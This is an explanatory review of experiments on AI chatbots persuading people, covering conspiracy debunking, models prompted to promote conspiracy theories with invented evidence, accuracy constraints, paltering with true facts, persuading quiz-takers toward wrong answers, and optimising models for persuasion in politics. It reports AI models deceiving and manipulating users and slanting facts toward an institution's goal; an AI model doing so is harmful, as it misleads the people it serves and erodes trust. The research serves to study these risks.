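Confidence in US elections rose by 9.6 points on a 100-point scale, and by 14.7 among people who started below the midpoint. Two weeks later, after Trump had won, the gain in the full sample was 3.6 points. This is a cautious estimate because Stagnaro and colleagues treated anyone who didn't return for the follow-up as having gone back to their original view. Trump's victory may also have raised confidence in the control group, hiding part of the effect.

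The researchers in this study took the most care over accuracy. They chose the facts in advance from publicly verifiable sources, and they debunked false claims by Democrats as well as Republicans. They do not report checking the assistant's answers.

### The results side by side

| Belief | People | Compared with | Immediate effect (points) | Effect in standard deviations | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
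| Attempt on Trump | 472 | Unrelated conversation | −7.0 | 0.38 | Not measured |
| Attempt on Trump | 472 | Fact list | −5.6 | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Killing of Kirk | 1,042 | Unrelated conversation | −7.5 | 0.37 | Not measured |
| Killing of Kirk | 1,042 | Fact list | −6.5 | 0.35 | Not measured |
| Antisemitic theories | 1,224 | Unrelated conversation | −13.1 | 0.64 | About half after five weeks |
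| Antisemitic theories | 1,224 | Bare warning | −9.3 | 0.46 | About half after five weeks |
| Election fraud, first experiment | 1,170 | AI barred from using evidence | −4.1 | 0.22 | Not measured |
| Election fraud, second experiment | 598 | Unrelated conversation | −4.4 | 0.24 | Not measured |
| Confidence in elections | 871 | Course on government | +9.6 | 0.64 | +3.6 after two weeks |

The effects in these rows are not directly comparable. Most are changes in a person's rating of their own theory, but the last is a rise in the average of four questions about elections in general. It is also easier to outperform an unrelated conversation than a warning or a list of facts. The two election-fraud rows show results for the information-tailored conversation, and their totals come from the supplement, which covers slightly fewer people than the 1,802 in the abstract.

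The effect on belief in fraud in the 2020 election was smaller than the effect on beliefs about the assassination attempt on Trump, even though there is far more evidence about the election than there was about the attempt a week after it happened. Who takes part and what the belief means to them may matter as much as the amount of evidence available.

### People who aren't paid to listen

No published randomised study seems to have tested debunking conversations with unpaid participants. The closest evidence comes from the DebunkBot website, which had no control group and whose visitors had gone looking for a debunking chatbot.

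The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a planned field experiment in which Brazilians who distrusted their electoral institutions would talk with an AI over WhatsApp during the October 2026 national elections. No results appear to be public as of early December. The conversations were to rely on perspective-taking, critical-thinking exercises and motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for change. We might therefore learn little about debunking with evidence from even a clear result.

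Without such tests, the effect on believers in general is unknown. It is roughly

(share who start a conversation) × (share who finish) × (effect on those who finish).

The paid experiments estimate only how much belief falls among people who finish a conversation. The average effect across all believers also depends on how many start one and how many of those finish. If 2% of believers started a conversation, half of them finished, and belief fell by 12 points among those who finished, the average fall would be 0.12 points. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* raises the option of having a search engine or a social network offer the conversations, which could greatly increase the shares who start and finish. The same study suggests being open about the chatbot's aims and instructions, so that people are less likely to see it as part of the conspiracy.

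Unpaid people can also leave as soon as the AI annoys them. Even when participants were paid, 15% of those in the information-tailored chat quit the first election-fraud experiment, compared with 7% of those whose AI offered no evidence. But in the second experiment, people quit the chat about cats and dogs just as often, so some may have left because they dislike long chats.

The AI's accuracy could also differ outside surveys. The conversations that fact-checkers and automated scorers have examined were short and stayed on one theory. Someone arguing with a chatbot for an hour at home can bring up more obscure material, which is harder for the AI to get right.

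## Whether the same method can spread false beliefs

If people change their minds because an AI's claims seem relevant and credible, an AI that invents such claims should be able to change minds too. Costello and colleagues tested this in the 2026 experiments that also provided GPT-4o's accuracy scores. They randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that argued either for a conspiracy theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking").

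The researchers wanted to know whether there is a truth advantage, meaning that an AI persuades people more when it argues for true claims than for false ones. Most of the participants' theories were false, so a truth advantage would mean that debunking changed beliefs more than bunking did.

### Starting from the middle of the scale

Someone who rates a theory at 90 on the Belief scale can fall by 90 points but rise by only 10. An experiment on believers would therefore make debunking look stronger even if the arguments on both sides were equally persuasive. Believers also tend to know the case for their theory already, so an AI arguing for it has little to add. An experiment on people who reject the theory would have the opposite bias.

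The researchers therefore looked for people who could be persuaded in either direction. They asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to give their reasons for believing and doubting it. GPT-4o checked that the answer showed real uncertainty, and anyone who failed got one more try. Participants then rated a one-sentence summary of the theory, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 went on to a conversation.

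| Experiment | Participants | AI | Permission to invent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,092 | GPT-4o with safeguards removed | Yes |
| 2 | 814 | Standard GPT-4o | Yes |
| 3 | 818 | Standard GPT-4o | No, with a truth constraint |
| 4 | 1,272 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Grok 4 | Yes |

The bunking prompt in experiments 1, 2 and 4 told the AI to make the most compelling case it could, to argue as a confident expert and to keep going if the person pushed the conversation off topic. The debunking prompt was the same, except that it told the AI to argue the opposite side. Participants typically sent four or five messages, and the median conversation lasted between five and ten minutes.

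None of the experiments had a control conversation. Random assignment still gives a fair estimate of how far apart bunking and debunking push people, but not of how much each contributes. Suppose belief would have drifted upwards by δ points without any persuasion. Then

rise after bunking = bunking effect + δ,

fall after debunking = debunking effect − δ.

Adding the two lines cancels δ, but subtracting one from the other doubles it. If belief would have risen by two points anyway, debunking would be four points stronger, relative to bunking, than it looks. Drift this large seems unlikely here, because the researchers did not select people with extreme ratings, and even the believers in the *Just the Facts* control group drifted down by only 1.4 points. A downward drift among unsure people would mean the comparison slightly understates bunking.

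### Nearly equal effects

Costello and colleagues reported the first three experiments in January 2026 and added the fourth in July. In the January figures, standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for a conspiracy theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against one, a difference in size that chance could easily explain. GPT-4o without safeguards was also about equally persuasive in both directions. OpenAI's safeguards did essentially nothing to stop the standard model from promoting conspiracy theories when prompted to.

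The July version corrected some ratings because a few of the AI's summaries had given the official account instead of the conspiracy theory. Its figures differ from January's, but it still found no consistent evidence of a truth advantage with four newer models included.

Debunking conspiracy theories and promoting them changed beliefs by similar amounts on average, but debunking produced more very large changes, such as shifts of 40 points or more. Since the averages were similar, promoting the theories must have produced more small or moderate changes. For example, ten people who each rise by 12 points have about the same average change in size as two who fall by 45 and eight who fall by about 4. One possible reason for the difference is that the evidence against a false theory sometimes includes a fact that settles the matter, while a case for it has to rely on suggestive details. This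 is only a guess, because a model permitted to invent evidence could also have invented something decisive. The researchers suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing lasting or consequential changes, which would need a follow-up to confirm.

People rated the bunking AI as more informative and more collaborative than the debunking AI, and afterwards they reported more trust in AI. Invented evidence is always new to the listener, while the debunking AI often had to repeat an official account that the person had already heard and half doubted. The ratings are worrying because they suggest that people can't tell whether a conversation misled them by how helpful it felt. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for ratings like these would be rewarding it for bunking.

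Unlike the other newer models, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, even though its prompt asked it to and permitted lying. The refusals must have come from how OpenAI trained it. That training doesn't seem to have removed its ability to argue against conspiracy theories, because the same model debunked them successfully in *Just the Facts*. A developer can evidently build a model that will debunk conspiracy theories but largely refuse to promote them.

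Such a model still has to decide which theories to refuse to argue for. If it refused every request to argue that officials had plotted in secret, it would also refuse to make the case for a real conspiracy such as MKULTRA. The experiment included too few true theories to show how GPT-5.2 handles them.

### What people would post

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share each one. Five language models, which did not know whether the AI had been bunking or debunking, rated each post's stance from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it). The researchers took the median rating and combined it with the person's willingness to share:

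score = (stance − 50) × chance of sharing.

If someone wrote a post with a stance of 80 and had a 40% chance of sharing it, the post would score (80 − 50) × 0.4 = 12. If the person then wrote a post with a stance of 30 and was equally likely to share it, that post would score (30 − 50) × 0.4 = −8, a change of 20 points against the theory.

Debunking had a large effect on this score and bunking had little. So the AI could make people believe a conspiracy theory more, but it hardly made them more willing to promote it. Perhaps people hesitate to endorse a conspiracy theory in public even when they find it more plausible, whereas posting a correction carries less risk of looking foolish.

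GPT-5.2's refusals probably account for some of the difference. The preregistered analysis counted every conversation, including refusals, and gave the four models equal weight. Suppose bunking by the other three models moved posts 10 points towards the theory. The average would be 7.5 if GPT-5.2 did nothing, and 5 if it argued against the theory and moved posts 10 points the other way. Refusals by one model in four could halve the average, but they are unlikely to reduce a large effect to almost none.

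The posts were also hypothetical. Nobody published them or had to deal with the replies, and people may misjudge what they would share.

### Undoing the damage

Every participant in the bunking groups received a correction before leaving. They first read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o that had been told to identify and rebut each false claim. This copy had the full transcript of the earlier conversation, including the persuader's instructions.

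In the first three experiments, people typically believed the theory less after the correction than they had at the start, so the correction did more than cancel the effect of the bunking. The July version confirms that corrections could reverse that effect.

The correction was made under nearly ideal conditions. It came within minutes, addressed each claim the person had just read, and came with an admission that the earlier AI had probably misled them. Someone who meets a bunking chatbot online will probably get none of this. A fact-checker a month later won't have the transcript, and the person may no longer remember which claims changed their mind.

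### The truth constraint

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence. They told it that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments" and asked it to aim for both accuracy and persuasion. The rest of the procedure was the same as in the second experiment.

The persuasive cost of accuracy is the effect without the truth constraint minus the effect with it. A positive cost means that the AI persuades less when it has to be accurate. These are the January figures:

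| | Bunking | Debunking |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy score without the constraint | 77 | 89 |
| Average accuracy score with the constraint | 90 | 91 |
| Effect without the constraint (points) | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Effect with the constraint (points) | 4.8 | 11.2 |
| Persuasive cost of accuracy (points) | 7.1 | 1.7 |

The July version counted claims more selectively, and its debunking scores are a point or two lower than these.

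The constraint made bunking claims about as accurate as debunking claims, narrowing the gap from 12 points to one, which could be due to chance. It also reduced the effect of bunking by well over half, but reduced the effect of debunking very little.

The accuracy constraint reduced the effect of bunking by 7.1 points, which is statistically reliable (p < 0.001). Under the constraint, the effect was 4.8 points for bunking and 11.2 for debunking, and that gap is also reliable. The constraint reduced the effect of debunking by 1.7 points, which is not statistically reliable. A rough calculation from the published intervals, assuming the effects in the second experiment were about as precise as those in the third, gives a range of about 4 to 10 points for the reduction in bunking and −1 to 5 for the reduction in debunking. The constraint might therefore have left debunking as effective as before,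 or it might have removed over a third of its effect. The two reductions differ by 5.4 points, with a rough range from 1 to 10, so the constraint very probably weakened bunking more.

The missing control group matters less here because subtracting one effect from the other cancels out any drift in belief that was the same in both experiments.

A more serious weakness is that the drop in the AI's ability to promote conspiracy beliefs comes from comparing two experiments, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between them. The average participant was about 59 in the second experiment and 48 in the third. But debunking did not become much weaker, as it should have if younger people were just harder to persuade. The July version also labels every result from the third experiment exploratory, because the researchers had not preregistered it separately. They had, however, decided on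 the new instruction before collecting the data.

Also, the new prompt both removed the permission to lie and added an order to be truthful, and removing the permission might have been enough by itself. This hardly matters for someone writing a prompt, since nobody would add the order and keep the permission, but it matters more for predicting what an ordinary chatbot would do if asked to argue for a conspiracy theory without any mention of accuracy.

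### What honesty cost the debunkers

GPT-4o persuaded people out of conspiracy theories about as well when it had to be accurate as when it could lie. This doesn't settle whether some falsehoods would have made the 2024 debunking conversations more persuasive, because the standard model lied very little when debunking, even when allowed to. Requiring accuracy therefore changed little of what it wrote and couldn't be expected to make it much less persuasive.

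The model with its safeguards removed provides a better test of whether false claims aid persuasion, because it did make more of them. Its debunking was not detectably more persuasive than the accurate version's, but this model also wrote about a third fewer words per conversation, which may have made it less persuasive.

The experiments therefore show that a model prompted to debunk loses little persuasiveness by being accurate. As in 2024, the researchers only prompted the models, so it remains unknown how much more persuasive falsehoods could make a model trained to persuade.

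### Why bunking became weaker

The constraint removed false claims from the AI's case, and it also kept GPT-4o from really arguing for the theory in about 15% of the bunking conversations. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the AI often began by supporting the theory, then turned against it as it set out accurate information. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, slightly more than in an average debunking conversation. In the debunking group, the AI failed to argue for its assigned side in fewer than 1% of conversations.

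This makes it possible to divide up the 7.1 points. If x is the average rise in the conversations where the AI did argue for the theory, then

0.854x + 0.146 × (−14.4) = 4.8,

which gives x ≈ 8.1. So about 3.8 of the 7.1 points came from the AI making a weaker case (11.9 − 8.1), and about 3.3 came from the AI changing sides. The division is approximate, because it treats every conversation without the constraint as a real attempt to persuade.

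The January version says the effect among real attempts was 67% smaller than with the standard model, but its other figures imply a reduction of about a third. The 67% is probably the share of the effect that remained, since 8.1 is 68% of 11.9.

The conversations in which the AI changed sides are probably not a random sample. It may have given up on the theories with the least evidence in their favour, leaving the more defensible ones among the conversations in which it did argue for the theory. Costello and colleagues therefore compared those conversations with debunking conversations in which the AI would also have agreed to argue for the theory. Bunking was still 3.2 points less effective, with an interval from 0.2 to 6.1. This is the cleanest test of whether the truth is more persuasive when both sides have to be accurate, and the difference is only just distinguishable from chance.

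The 8-point effect from mostly accurate claims is about as large as the drop in belief that debunking produced in the days after the attempt on Trump's life and the killing of Charlie Kirk.

### Misleading people with true claims

The AI could still raise belief under the constraint by paltering, or misleading people with true statements. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) distinguish this from lying by omission, where the deceiver stays silent and lets a false belief stand. Their best-known example is from January 1998, when an interviewer asked Bill Clinton about Monica Lewinsky. He said "there is not a sexual relationship", which was true because the relationship had ended months earlier, but many viewers concluded that there had never been one.

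An AI can easily make a misleading case for a conspiracy theory using only true statements. World Trade Center 7, an office tower near the Twin Towers, collapsed on the afternoon of 11 September 2001. An AI arguing that explosives brought it down could say that no plane hit the building, that government investigators took until 2008 to publish their final explanation, and that they accepted that part of the building was in free fall for about two seconds. The AI might not mention that burning debris from the North Tower started fires in the building that burned for about seven hours, or that the investigators explained the free fall by the buckling of the columns underneath.

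A listener goes wrong by treating the facts they hear as a fair sample of all the facts. Suppose 20 independent facts bear on a theory. Five are each twice as likely if the theory is true, and 15 are each twice as likely if it is false. Someone who starts at 50% and learns all 20 should multiply the odds by 2⁵ × (1/2)¹⁵, or about 1/1,000, and end up almost certain the theory is false. If they hear only the first five and take them to be representative, they will multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32 and end up at 97%. A listener who knew that the speaker had picked the five best facts for the theory would hardly change their estimate, because almost any theory has a few facts in its favour.

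This also helps explain why the constraint hurt bunking much more than debunking. The debunker can draw on 15 facts and the bunker on five. When the listener asks a good question, a bunker that has to answer accurately may have to bring up one of the debunker's 15. Without the constraint, it can make up as many claims as it needs.

The accuracy scores fit this account. Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest average accuracy. In these conversations, belief rose by 13.4 points when the model had no safeguards, by 9.7 with the standard model and by 8.2 with the constraint. The researchers did not assign conversations to be accurate, so this group may overrepresent theories with more true evidence behind them. Still, the AI could strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory without making many false claims.

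Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, does not always involve leaving something out. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested 12 model configurations on 160 invented scenarios. Each scenario included three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each model summarised the facts once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up. The models received no instruction to mislead anyone.

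The models nearly always kept all the facts. Even for the model that changed its selection most, the imbalance was one fact in about 11 scenarios. Instead, the models tended to move favourable facts forward and described costs in softer terms, for instance by turning a maximum of $8,900 into "just $8,900". An automated judge scored each mention of a fact as 1 if the wording favoured the institution's goal, −1 if it worked against the goal and 0 if it was neutral. When the models were given the goal, the average score rose by 0.15 to 0.30, depending on the model.

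Giannouris and colleagues did not test whether these changes misled readers. Their models also had only six facts, so leaving one out would have been easy to notice. An AI arguing about World Trade Center 7 can choose from far more, so omission is probably a bigger part of bunking than of these summaries. But the results suggest that a rule against leaving out important facts would not stop a model from slanting the ones it includes.

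### Questions with a known answer

Conspiracy theories are poorly suited to testing whether true claims persuade better than false ones, because few are certainly true and researchers can't assign people to be unsure about them. Quiz questions avoid part of this problem. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3 and some different questions.

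| Persuader | Correct answers when alone | When the persuader argued for the right answer | When the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| Paid human | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

Both models lowered quiz scores more when they argued for wrong answers than they raised them when they argued for right ones. But people who took the quiz alone already got about 70% right, so scores had much more room to fall than to rise. Claude raised scores by 12.2 of a possible 29.8 points (41%) when it argued for right answers, and lowered them by 15.1 of a possible 70.2 points (22%) when it argued for wrong ones. As a share of the possible change, its effect was clearly larger when it argued for right answers. On the log-odds scale, which statisticians often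 use for percentages because it stretches out the ends, the two effects were almost equal, at 0.69 and 0.65.

Whether truth appears to have an advantage depends on the choice of scale, so the quiz can't settle that question. It does show that Claude could mislead people who had money at stake, and did so better than paid humans. An AI can use words like "absolutely" and "completely" whether its claims are true or false. Claude used more of these words than the human persuaders did, and Liu and colleagues found that this was associated with more persuasion.

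The clearest advantage for truth appeared over time. With each further question, people became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude towards a wrong answer, but their willingness to follow it towards a right one did not fall significantly. People who caught the AI in an error apparently learned to distrust it. Those who had stayed at least 80% confident of a correct answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less afterwards (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6%).

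They can only learn this if they know enough to catch it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students harder questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, on which they did no better than guessing. GPT-4.5, which was allowed to lie, then discussed five of the questions with each student. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about, and the AI always disagreed with the student's answer. The AI was no more persuasive on this question when it argued for the right answer. In the first experiment, it persuaded students 82% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 76% when it argued for the right one, a difference that could be due to chance.

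The opening question gave a different result. Students had answered it confidently, and the AI had no track record yet for them to judge. When it disagreed with them, it persuaded 84% of those who were wrong and 57% of those who were right. People who are confident and right presumably know something that helps them resist a bad argument, which unsure people lack. Jones and colleagues found this difference in an exploratory analysis, not a preregistered test, but it was statistically reliable when they combined the two experiments.

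Many students who knew the correct answer could still be talked out of it. In a third experiment, the AI argued against the correct answer that each student was surest of. Among students who never found out whether the AI's earlier advice had been right, 38% to 48% gave up their answer, and an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was no less persuasive than one that had always been right. A record of accuracy makes a later lie more effective once people can see it. When students learned the correct answers along the way, the AI that had been right four times persuaded 67% of them, compared with 21% for the AI that had been wrong each time.

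### Whether truth has an advantage

The simplest reading of the bunking experiments is that truth has no inherent advantage in persuasion. People who were unsure moved about as far towards false theories as away from them, the result held for more than one model, and the students' least confident answers followed the same pattern. On this reading, the 2024 conversations worked mainly because an AI made a detailed case to people who couldn't easily check it, and the accuracy of that case mattered little.

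The other reading gives more weight to the third experiment, in which neither side could lie and arguing against a conspiracy theory changed belief more than twice as much as arguing for one. If truth had no advantage, that constraint should have weakened both sides equally.

These readings are compatible if the advantage comes from the evidence rather than the audience. People who are unsure seem to be poor at telling true claims from invented ones, so inventing claims does not make a persuader less effective. But most true claims about a false theory count against it, so a persuader who promotes the theory using only true claims runs short of material or ends up arguing for the other side. This account fits the experiments best, though the part about honest bunkers who stay on their assigned side depends on that marginal 3.2-point difference.

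Choosing unsure people made the comparison fair, but they were also the people least able to notice a falsehood. Among people who know a subject well, truth may have an advantage even when the AI can lie, as it did with the confident students. But people mostly ask an AI about things they don't already know, so this advantage may not protect them. Confidence is also a poor guide to knowledge about conspiracy theories, since many firm believers are wrong.

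The size of the advantage therefore depends heavily on who controls the AI's instructions. Requiring the AI to be truthful barely weakens debunking, so an honest operator has no reason to leave that requirement out. Someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can raise belief by 7 more points by leaving it out, and can write a prompt that permits lying, as the researchers did. Only the developer can keep the AI accurate regardless of what the operator wants, and of the four newer models in the July version, only GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. Even a truth requirement that nobody could remove would not prevent paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Under that requirement, an AI that argued for the conspiracy theory as instructed still raised belief by about 8 points, using claims that scored 90 out of 100 for accuracy.

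## Accuracy when AI is optimised to persuade

In the conspiracy experiments, researchers told the models to persuade but did not train them to do it or select their most persuasive replies. The best evidence on how such training and selection affect accuracy comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues, conducted between December 2024 and May 2025.

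On a 100-point scale, participants rated their support for a policy, such as cutting UK carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. An AI then argued for the policy for about nine minutes on average, and participants rated their support again. The effects below are differences in support between these participants and a control group, not changes on the Belief scale.

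Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied the model, its rhetorical strategy, whether it had personal details about the participant, and whether a second model selected its replies. Post-training for persuasion increased the AI's persuasive effect by as much as 51%. Prompting the AI to argue with facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from just prompting it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the participant added only about 0.4 points.

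Both stronger methods tended to make the AI less accurate. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search scored each from 0 to 100. It scored 81% of them above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. To check the scorer, they had two professional fact-checkers rate 198 messages, and the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with the scorer's at 0.84. But the researchers had chosen messages whose accuracy ranged evenly from very low to very high, which makes a high correlation more likely. The messages also all came from one version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence of how well the scorer handles other models' claims.

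Among open models with the same chat training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Whether a more persuasive model is less accurate therefore depends on how it became more persuasive.

### How a reward model selects replies

The form of post-training that worked used a reward model, a second AI that predicts how persuasive a reply will be:

1. The researchers took 56,283 earlier conversations and recorded how far each participant's view had moved.
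2. They cut each conversation off after each turn, producing several partial conversations.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how far the person would have moved by the end. They also trained it on side tasks, such as predicting the person's next message, to stop it from overfitting.
4. In new experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies to each message from the participant, or 20 in the last study.
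5. The reward model scored these replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

None of these steps checks whether a reply is true. The procedure filters the persuading model's replies without training the model.

The cost to accuracy depends on how persuasiveness and accuracy are related among the possible replies. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 replies is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. If r is the correlation between a reply's score and its accuracy, and the relationship is linear, then

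expected change in accuracy = 1.63 × r,

measured in standard deviations of accuracy. With no correlation, selecting for persuasion leaves accuracy unchanged on average. With a correlation of −0.1, accuracy falls by 0.16 standard deviations. Choosing from 20 replies increases the multiplier only to 1.87, but choosing from 1,000 increases it to 3.24, so a more powerful search turns the same weak correlation into a larger loss.

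Accuracy fell only slightly in the experiments. For two open Llama models from Meta, the reward model increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The smaller Llama model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

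When the researchers instead trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 conversations that had changed people's views more than expected, the models' claims became more accurate, by 4.9 percentage points, but not detectably more persuasive. The researchers had left out conversations with the weakest models, so the Llama models may have been copying examples that were more accurate than their own writing.

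Accuracy fell much more with an ordinary product update. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed, so they could not attribute the drop to training for persuasion.

### How asking for more facts lowers accuracy

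The prompt that asked for facts and evidence produced the clearest trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. This table gives averages from the last of the three studies, across conversations with and without the reward model. "Other" covers the seven other strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values.

| Model | Prompt | Claims per conversation | Share accurate | Effect (points) |
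|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Other | 2.9 | 89.5% | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Facts | 10.9 | 84.4% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | Other | 8.3 | 82.0% | 10.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Facts | 22.3 | 72.2% | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Other | 9.4 | 78.3% | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Facts | 27.8 | 62.1% | 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | Other | 13.0 | 73.2% | 9.0 |
| Grok-3 | Facts | 35.3 | 44.9% | 11.8 |

Rand, who also worked on this study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that an AI that needs a million facts will eventually run out of good ones and use worse ones. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes this explanation as Rand's suspicion, and the study did not test it directly.

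In the simplest version of this idea, a model can recall some number A of accurate claims for its side and uses them all before inventing any. If it has to make N claims, and N is larger than A, the accurate share is A/N. With 17 accurate claims and a quota of 28, that share is 61%, almost exactly the accuracy of the March version of GPT-4o. But this version of the idea also predicts no errors with a quota of nine, and when GPT-4o made about that many claims, over a fifth were inaccurate.

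The table supports a more gradual version. Multiplying the number of claims by the share that were accurate gives about 7.4 accurate claims per conversation for the March GPT-4o with other prompts and 17.3 with the facts prompt. The facts prompt added 18.4 claims per conversation, of which 9.9, or 54%, were accurate. The same calculation gives 82% for the August GPT-4o, 66% for GPT-4.5 and 28% for Grok-3. These figures are rough because the published accuracy is an average over conversations rather than claims. For all four models, though, the extra claims were less accurate than those made with other prompts, and the models that added the most claims had the least accurate additions.

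The number of claims may not fully explain the drop in accuracy. The prompt also told the AI to "focus on NEW information" that the person was unlikely to know, and to cite specific studies. Obscure details are harder to recall correctly than familiar ones, so a model might have become less accurate even with a quota of five claims. An experiment that asked for many well-known facts could separate the two explanations. None of the prompts required the AI to be accurate, so the experiments don't show how many true claims the models could have produced if instructed to.

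The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and post-training. It was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed with the policy. With this combination, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all the versions tested. That works out to roughly three times as many accurate claims per conversation and more than seven times as many inaccurate ones.

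Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that AI might outdo even elite human persuaders because it can quickly produce large amounts of information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since tested AI against top competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found it more persuasive.

### Whether the false claims do the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues tested in two ways whether inaccurate claims caused persuasion or only accompanied it. Both results suggest that the inaccuracy was a by-product.

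First, the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would persuade better than the truth. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary facts prompt, and the persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak test because the instruction to lie barely changed accuracy. If the model made about nine claims per conversation, which was typical for the facts prompt in that study, it added roughly one false claim in every four conversations, too few to expect much effect on people's views.

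Second, they compared all the experimental conditions using a regression of the form

effect = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims).

The value of c was not significantly above zero in any of the studies, so a message with ten claims was not detectably more persuasive if more of them were false.

This result suggests only that false claims persuade no better than true ones; they may still persuade. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point larger effect. If claims cause persuasion at that rate whether or not they are true, the roughly 10.5 inaccurate claims in a fact-heavy conversation with the March GPT-4o contributed about 3.2 points of its 15.4-point effect. Deleting them without replacement would remove about a fifth of the effect, while replacing them with true claims would leave it unchanged. The amount of persuasion lost by requiring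 accuracy would then depend on how many unused true claims are available.

The 0.30 estimate for each extra claim comes from comparing strategies that also differ in other ways, so the real effect may be smaller. In the conspiracy conversations in *Just the Facts*, extra specific claims made almost no difference. Persuasiveness also depends on more than the number of claims, since Grok-3 made the most claims but was less persuasive than GPT-4.5.

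GPT-4.5 and the March version of GPT-4o were equally persuasive with the facts prompt, but 72% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate, compared with 62% of GPT-4o's. Reaching this level of persuasiveness therefore did not require GPT-4o's additional errors.

### Arguing for a candidate

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. An AI argued for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random. Science News reports that in the United States, talking to an AI that supported the candidate they opposed moved people about two to four points towards that candidate on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points.

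The effects on voting intentions were also larger outside the United States. The last column gives the increase in the share of people who said they would vote for a candidate when their AI argued for that candidate rather than the rival.

| Country | Participants | Candidate | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 2,300 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | About 2,300 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
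| Canada | 1,530 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | 1,530 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | 2,118 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | 2,118 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

In Canada and Poland, some participants talked to an AI instructed to avoid facts and evidence, as in the no-facts version of the conspiracy conversations. In Canada, the share who would vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after an ordinary conversation but by only 2.5 after one without facts. There was no detectable difference between the two kinds of conversation for Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. Voting intentions are a crude measure, though, because someone can come to like a candidate much more and still not vote for them. These results support the importance of evidence less strongly than the conspiracy experiments do.

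In all three countries, according to Nature Asia (2025), the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the political right, even though their prompts told them to stay truthful. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". If a model's training text contains fewer accurate arguments for one candidate, or more false ones, the model will make more mistakes when arguing for that candidate. The scoring could also contribute to the gap if the automated checker relied on sources that favour one side.

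The side with more inaccurate claims was not reliably more persuasive. The AI's effect on votes was slightly larger for the right-wing candidate in Canada and smaller in the United States and Poland, and chance could explain all three differences. This fits the British study's finding that inaccuracy was a by-product, though the experiments were not designed to test that.

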